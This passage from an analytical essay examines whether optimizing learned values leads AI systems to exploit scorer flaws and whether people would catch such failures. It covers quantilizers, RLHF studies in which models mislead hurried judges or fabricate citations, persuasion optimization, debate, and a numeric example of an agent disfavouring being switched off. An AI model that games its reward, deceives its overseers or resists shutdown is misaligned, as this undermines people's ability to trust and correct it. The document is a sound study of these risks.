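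He illustrates this with two children. The first child's mother makes him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, while the second child's mother makes him care about actually working hard and behaving well. At first the children act alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that time spent near the teacher slightly raises her ratings. Much later, he finds that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head would make his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second child has no reason to scribble the symbols because doing so doesn't involve any work.

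The second child can still compare plans and choose the one that seems best. Turner's distinction is between an agent whose goal is a high rating and one that uses ratings as a tool to reach some other goal. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid plans that only look as if they will produce diamonds. If it can think about its own planning, it can predict that an exhaustive search would turn up plans that fool it, and so decide against running one.

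Turner also doubts that realistic agents consider many plans. He usually considers three at most, and most of his thinking goes into coming up with them. The number of plans makes a large difference if the scorer rarely makes serious mistakes. If it hugely overrates one option in every million, three random plans have only a three in a million chance of including an overrated one.

Many mistakes are milder than that. Suppose plans' true values and the scorer's errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of three plans has a score of 1.2 and a true value of 0.6, while the best-looking of 10,000 has a score of 5.4 and a true value of 2.7. The overestimate grows, but so does the true value, so a wider search is still worthwhile. Turner's argument is needed for scorers with rare, enormous errors.

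### Good by whose lights

The commenter cfoster0 defended a view similar to Turner's, using the example of diamonds and "liemonds", which are fakes that an agent's value function counts as diamonds. If training has rewarded the agent for making real diamonds, it will have learned to think about geology and manufacturing, since those thoughts led to rewards. It has no such reason to look for loopholes in its concept of a diamond. The agent could search for liemonds, but cfoster0 saw no reason to assume that it would.

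The opponent in that exchange replied that training may reward the habit of looking for loopholes. Say the agent finds a new flaw in its value function every 100 training steps, and the engineers need 50 steps to correct it. Until then, exploiting the flaw earns the agent high scores, which strengthens the habit. The correction changes the value function but may leave the habit intact. After deployment, the agent meets unfamiliar situations where nobody has corrected the value function's flaws. cfoster0 replied that habits that lead to real diamonds get steady rewards, so they would gradually crowd out the search for loopholes.

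That disagreement is about how networks learn, and experiments could address it. A more basic objection is that an agent may not regard a scorer's mistake as a mistake. A plan that the agent's designers would call an exploit could look to the agent like a clever new idea. One of Turner's defenders accepted a version of this point and said he had been thinking of an agent that could be wrong about a plan's consequences but not about how good those consequences were.

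In the water supply example, the agent has strong reason to avoid the plan with the broken filter but no reason to avoid draining the next town's river, because its values don't count that harm. Turner's argument therefore gives much better grounds for expecting an agent to avoid errors in its world model than errors in its values.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, illustrated the objection with a manufacturing example. An agent that values diamonds finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, and it has to decide whether the results are still diamonds. With a huge fleet of factories, even a saving of 0.001% is worth a lot, so the agent has a reason to keep testing how impure something can be and still fit its concept of a diamond. It does this to be efficient, without trying to trick anyone. Shah also pointed out that training might instil slightly wrong values to begin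 with. If people mistakenly rewarded the agent for pictures of diamonds, it might sincerely want pictures.

Turner answers that values can be imperfect without being useless. He thinks of a value as an influence on decisions in certain situations, and an agent that loses one such influence need not end up planning for a universe without diamonds. This seems right about missing influences, but Shah's examples concern influences that point the wrong way, and a capable agent would act on those as competently as on the right ones.

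Competition might also push agents to search more widely, since one critic warned that an AI that searches less will lose to an otherwise equal AI that searches more. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that looks at every plan has to spend effort protecting itself from its own search. The critic replied that people also limit their searches and still invent cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, with as many chances to stumble on a dangerous idea. Turner accepted that people sometimes talk themselves into such ideas, but noted that other people are often trying to persuade them.

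Another participant argued that a capable planner wouldn't choose the plan with the highest estimated value, because predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that the top-rated plan is mostly a lucky guess. Better methods, they said, use a softmax, which makes a plan's probability proportional to exp(value/temperature). This is the tilted distribution with a uniform prior and a guidance weight of 1/temperature, so the weight is finite, whereas always choosing the top-rated plan corresponds to an infinite weight. The critic replied that a finite weight doesn't help if the difference in value is large. If an agent rates letting people switch it off 10 units below staying on, at a temperature of 1 it allows the switch-off about once in 22,000 times.

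The size of that difference depends on what the agent values. Joe Carlsmith has questioned whether intelligence alone makes an agent optimize to extremes, since an agent might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and then gain little by pushing further. Erdil gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a score with a ceiling. Its makers rewarded it only for winning, so when it is far ahead it makes more or less random moves instead of trying to win by more. But Turner expects that with a ceiling, many bad plans would reach the maximum rating along with the good ones.

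### Limiting the search with a quantilizer

A quantilizer is a proposed way to get some of the benefit of search while limiting the harm. It starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans a careful human would make. It ranks the plans by the learned score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. The expected harm is therefore also at most 1/q times as high:

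expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the trusted distribution) / q

Suppose 100 of a million trusted plans are secretly harmful. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the 10,000 plans the scorer rates highest. In the worst case, the scorer rates all 100 harmful plans highest, but the chance of picking one is still only 100 in 10,000, or 1%, and no scorer, however bad, can raise it further. In the same case, an agent that takes the single highest-rated plan would be certain to pick a harmful one.

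A KL limit gives much weaker protection than a quantilizer. The 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the trusted distribution. If a scorer gives the 100 harmful plans one high rating and every other plan the same lower rating, an exact tilt with the same divergence can pick a harmful plan 57% of the time. This also helps explain why a KL penalty may only delay exploitation, because it limits an average over all plans, whereas a quantilizer limits how much the probability of each plan can grow.

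Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since it makes any plan at most n times as likely as in a single sample. This doesn't help if bad results are already common, as wrong answers were in Yu and colleagues' test on varied reasoning questions.

The quantilizer also trades off quality against typicality. If the quality of trusted plans follows a bell curve, a plan seven standard deviations above average turns up about once in 780 billion. A quantilizer selective enough to find one could multiply the trusted distribution's harm by the same factor. The design is therefore reasonable for tasks a very good human could do on a good day, but works poorly for tasks no human could do.

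Repeated decisions weaken the limit too. Suppose an agent picks from the top tenth of actions on each of ten days. Each choice is at most ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, but the whole sequence can be 10¹⁰ times as likely. One critic of quantilizers described an AI whose goal is to turn off the stars. No single action does that, but the AI may still manage it if it rates each ordinary action by how much it helps. Quantilizing whole plans avoids the multiplication, but someone then has to supply a trusted distribution over those plans. Turner doubted that anyone would know which distribution to use or where to set the threshold.

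Erdil's objection to average-case guarantees also applies here, although he made it about face generators and learned values in general. If a face generator fails once in a million runs, someone corrects it and little is lost. But if a single mistake could be catastrophic, good average performance on test cases doesn't limit the damage. Suppose one trusted plan in a billion is catastrophic, far too few for any test to find. A quantilizer with q = 0.1% could raise that to one in a million for each decision. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million independent decisions would be 63%.

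Ronny Fernandez, who was debating Erdil, would have been fairly happy with a failure rate of one in a million. He had started from the idea that a superintelligence would aim for a worthless world about 70% of the time it was run. This did not reassure Erdil, who expected people to run many such systems on many decisions. The quantilizer's formula allows for this in principle, since a catastrophe's full damage counts towards the expected harm. But nobody can measure that expected harm from ordinary samples if nearly all of it comes from plans as rare as one in a billion.

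### When training does the pushing

Turner's argument is about what a finished agent wants, and he explicitly leaves aside the use of a grader in training. But training is also an optimizer. The image generators that Hong and colleagues trained did not plan or seek high scores, yet training on a flawed scorer still made misshapen limbs more likely, because it strengthened whatever the scorer rated highly. Training could therefore push an agent's behaviour towards a scorer's mistakes even if the agent never searched for them.

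*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, sets out when a main AI system is likely to exploit the "helper" models that train or check it. Exploitation is more likely if the helper's output directly provides the main system's training signal, or if more computing power is available for developing an exploit. It is also more likely if the main system has situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and how people are training and testing it. Exploitation is less likely when the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects the system for hidden goals.

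Reinforcement learning on a learned scorer meets the condition about training signals by design, but the damage is often partial. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, the best set-up had a hacking rate of 11.9%. That is far too high for an agent making important decisions, but far from the behavior of the single-minded maximizer in Yudkowsky's examples.

The fifth premise is therefore true of some designs and false of others. A planner that ranks an enormous number of plans by a learned score would satisfy it, and so would training that continues as long as the score rises. An agent that chooses among a few familiar plans would not, but it would be less useful for the problems people most want a superhuman AI to solve. Over-guided pictures are poor evidence about which of these designs people will build, because a person sets an image generator's guidance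 weight by hand and can lower it after seeing the result.

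## Failures people can see and failures they cannot

People can fix a bad picture by lowering the guidance weight only if they can see that it is bad. The sixth premise is that nobody would catch the failure of learned values in time to correct it. People might not notice it at all, or might notice it only after the damage is done.

### Judging a face and judging an action

The premise is false for the most familiar artifacts of image generators. Anyone can see that a face is orange, so users complain or lower the guidance weight, and engineers publish fixes such as dynamic thresholding.

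In 2022, Ronny Fernandez and Ege Erdil discussed Grace's post. Fernandez thought her comparison with faces was among the best parts and Erdil thought it was among the weakest, but they agreed it leaves out that people can't judge every action in the world as well as they can judge a drawing of a face. People judge such drawings almost perfectly, so it is very hard to make one that looks right to them but isn't. Fernandez's example of something harder to judge was whether a diamond is still in a room. In many situations, a person would be satisfied that the diamond was there and be wrong, for instance if a thief had left a glass copy or put a photograph in front of the security camera.

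Erdil thought this would affect what a system learns from human judgements. A system has to do the task well to get high ratings from people who judge well, but if they judge badly, it can also get high ratings by predicting what its judge will believe. Erdil suspected predicting the judge might be easier to learn, because simulating one person could be simpler than working out what is true about a complicated world.

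Fernandez suggested a cautious scorer that would give high scores only to outcomes people confidently call good, and low scores when people are unsure or disagree. Erdil replied that an AI could still propose outcomes that people would confidently but wrongly call good. For example, 100 of 1,000 attractive plans might be bad, with people unsure about 90 of the bad ones and wrongly confident in the other 10. If people are confident in all the good plans, the cautious scorer cuts the share of bad plans from 10% to about 1%. That is a large improvement for an agent that picks one of the remaining plans at random, but an agent that searches for the plan people feel surest about might still pick one of the 10 bad ones.

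Fernandez concluded from Grace's post that the main obstacle is getting a system to reveal what it knows about an outcome that people can't check, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Fernandez reasoned that if networks can learn concepts as complicated as faces, the complexity of human values is a lesser obstacle. Erdil agreed that eliciting latent knowledge was a large part of the difficulty, but thought fragility still mattered because of the harm a single mistake could do.

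### What one mistake costs

Erdil's objection to relying on average performance rests on a distinction he credited to Paul Christiano. In a low-stakes problem, such as drawing faces, engineers can release a system, watch it fail and retrain it, but in a high-stakes problem one mistake can do irreversible damage.

He added that today's generators are good partly because people have seen their mistakes and corrected them many times. Grace's normal-looking faces are therefore evidence of what learning can do with that kind of correction, which might not be available for an agent whose mistakes are hidden or disastrous.

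A simple formula separates visibility from stakes. Let d be the chance that people notice a given kind of error each time it happens, and suppose they then fix it for good. On average, the error happens 1/d times before the fix, so if it costs c each time, the expected loss is

c / d

The error rate doesn't appear in the formula because a rarer error takes longer to find but does the same total damage before people notice it. The expected loss is about 1.1 bad pictures if people notice 90% of orange faces, and 1,000 false statements if they notice one false statement in 1,000. If c is a catastrophe, the loss is unacceptable even at d = 1, because one error still occurs.

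### Failures that raters reward

In a forum exchange with Zack Davis, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the failures to worry about are the ones human raters miss. Both wrote as invented characters. Davis's optimistic character pointed to the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, in which too much optimization produced summaries that people disliked, some with tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". The character argued that engineers could study failures like these while AI systems were still too weak to be dangerous, so the usual cycle of building, testing and fixing had not failed yet.

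Wentworth asked how anyone would know. When that cycle fails, it is usually because people haven't noticed a problem or are looking at the wrong thing, so they never start to fix it. If raters share a false belief, they reward a model for repeating it, even if the model was trained on the papers that refute it. If they have no time to check references, they reward answers with detailed ones, including invented ones. Raters also can't tell from reading advice that following it will do serious harm decades later, as leaded petrol did. Stiennon and colleagues could not have found any of these failures, because they used human ratings as their standard.

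Davis's character also asked why GPT-4 didn't threaten or bribe its raters, since it was clever enough to think of doing so. Wentworth answered that threats and empty promises don't work very well. He had once done a Boy Scout exercise in which each person tried to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. As he remembered it, only two people succeeded. One handed over a dollar, and the other, Wentworth, tricked his partner into thinking the exercise had ended. He expected training on human ratings to produce tricks of that kind, which don't look like failures to the person being tricked.

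He expected many such faults to go uncorrected in the near future without killing anyone. But he asked what would happen if systems with these faults became the basis for much more powerful ones, or supplied the ratings used to train them.

This argument is hard to test, because someone who expects hidden failures will not be reassured when raters find none. Wentworth's answer was to check a system's outputs against a better standard than the ratings used to train it. For example, an experimenter can train a model on hurried judgements and then grade it on questions with known answers.

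The objection applies much less to pictures. When Zhai and colleagues asked 100 people which images they preferred, those preferences were a reasonable final standard, because being liked is most of what users want from a picture. People can still misjudge images, as Gaziv and colleagues showed with altered animal photographs. But people who like a plan may know nothing about most of its consequences.

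### Why the known artifacts are mostly visible

People discover visible damage much more easily than hidden damage, so the known artifacts are not a representative sample of the damage strong guidance causes. Suppose half of all kinds of damage are visible in a single picture, and people discover 90% of the visible kinds but only 5% of the others. Then about 95% of the known kinds would be visible. Even if only a tenth of all kinds were visible, they would make up two-thirds of the known ones.

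This selection weakens the pictures as evidence for either side. The garish images presented as a warning show failures that people noticed and largely learned to avoid, so image generators are safer than the warning implies. The fact that every known failure was obvious is also weak grounds for reassurance, because obvious failures were bound to make up most of the known ones.

Engineers who choose a guidance weight by looking at pictures remove the damage they can see and may leave damage that is harder to see. Lost variety is the clearest example. Any one of Metzer and colleagues' near-identical corgis in space would look fine to a user who asked for one. A person would notice the fault only by comparing several of them. Checking the same generator's pictures of houses would not have revealed it, because those stayed varied.

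The same thing can happen with features that matter more than a dog's pose. Suppose that at a weight of 1, men appear in 60% of a generator's pictures of doctors, and its implicit classifier gives pictures of men 1.2 times the probability of showing a doctor that it gives pictures of women. Exact tilting at a weight of 8 raises the share of men to 84%. A user can learn almost nothing about this shift from a single picture of a male doctor. A set of 20 would include about 17 men instead of 12, which someone might notice if they knew what to count.

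Researchers discovered the lost variety by comparing large sets of generated images with large sets of real ones. So a failure that no single output reveals can still be easy to measure once someone has good examples to compare against. Real photographs are plentiful, but nobody has a collection of correct long-term plans for a society.

### What training on approval does to the judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on hidden errors. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score higher on a learned measure of human approval. One task was to answer questions about long stories and argue for the answers, and the other was to write short programs. Human judges had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The experimenters knew the correct answers, so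 they could catch errors the judges missed.

Training made people approve more of the answers, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. The judges also got worse at rejecting wrong ones:

| Task and training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, scorer for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
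| Stories, general preference scorer | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For programs, the training score was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code. The trained model wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' own tests but were still wrong. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but the judges found the mistake more easily in the original model's program. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

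Later work casts doubt on the cause. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scorer never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human judges. Wen's team replied that cutting long inputs is common, and that they had hidden the stories from the scorer to imitate people with no time to read them.

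The figures in the table still describe how people judged those models. But the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead. When the model and its scorer both had access to the relevant facts, the model learned to answer correctly. When neither did, the model could learn little except persuasion. Neither version of the experiment tested the case in the sixth premise, where the agent knows the facts and its judge does not.

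In a much larger experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. In part of the study, they trained a scorer to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, and with 12 candidates it moves each reply only about 1.6 nats from the model's usual ones. With open models that had ordinary chat training, this method shifted opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

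The scorer measured persuasion, as intended, but did not measure accuracy. The inaccurate claims seem to be a side effect. The chosen replies contained more factual claims, and claims of any kind made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Choosing replies by score also had a much smaller effect on models that large AI companies had already trained extensively, adding only 0.6 points of persuasion on average. The result shows that optimizing for belief can lower accuracy, but not that it teaches models to lie because lying persuades best.

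Naboulsi (2026) has since tested Wentworth's example of invented references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reports the results of putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of openly available language models, taken from different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model on example answers and on people's preferences. Asking for citations made post-trained models fabricate more and the original models fabricate less, and the difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points.

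Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that rated the surface features of citations without checking whether the cited works existed. It gave higher scores to the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. This fits the pattern Wentworth described, but Naboulsi calls the link to reward "possibly, but not proven". Models that have learned to follow instructions might produce citations on request regardless of what raters liked. A prediction that fabrication would increase most where it was most tempting also failed. An experiment that changed the reward during training could settle whether reward is the cause.

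Anyone can detect a fake citation by looking up the reference, but most people don't because it takes time. In the formula above, d is low for ordinary readers and close to 1 for a librarian, so an AI company could correct this fault by paying for more checking. That wouldn't work for errors no checker would recognise, such as a mistaken belief shared by every expert.

Human ratings can also be unreliable when no model is influencing them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often make up an opinion on the spot. In two collections of ratings used for this kind of training, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If the verdict depends that much on who is rating, agreement with a panel of raters is weak evidence that a model has learned anyone's values.

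### Whether AI can help people notice

An AI might help people notice errors they can't see on their own. The simplest kind of help, showing people the AI's assessment, works badly for this purpose.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on the questions where the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. But the model alone got 37.7%, so people would have done nearly as well by copying it. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Splitting each question into smaller parts helped a lot with questions about long texts, but not at all with spotting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect the parts were about the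 subject of the conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive.

Doing their own research doesn't necessarily help people spot an AI system's mistakes. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told people that an AI system was right most of the time but not always. After looking things up online, people became more confident in the system's answers, including its wrong ones. In another experiment, people who first read the system's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions it got wrong, but not overall.

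Debate builds on that idea. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a person decides who is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debating unfamiliar topics in science and technology. People had to choose between a true statement and a false one, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was false half the time, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

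That is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups of people did better when they combined their answers in a weighted vote, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Replacing the people with weaker AI judges was less reliable, which matters because people can't judge enough debates to supervise millions of AI decisions. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

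Debaters can also win by appealing to a judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to early information. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it accused the real culprit. If the dishonest side used these tactics in the debates of Carro and colleagues, an effect of the same size could cancel about half of the gain. The experimenters kept only the rhetoric that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But nobody had trained these debaters to persuade human judges, and training might make them better at it.

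Help from AI can improve human judgement, but it works least well when the AI is wrong or deceptive, and those are the errors that matter most here. Companies may not be using the more promising methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

The sixth premise is therefore plausible when people have no independent way to check the result, or when the first mistake is too harmful to learn from. It is much weaker for errors that people could catch before the damage is done by looking longer, asking an expert or comparing the result with a known answer. Guided images are poor evidence for the premise because their worst faults are among the easiest to see.
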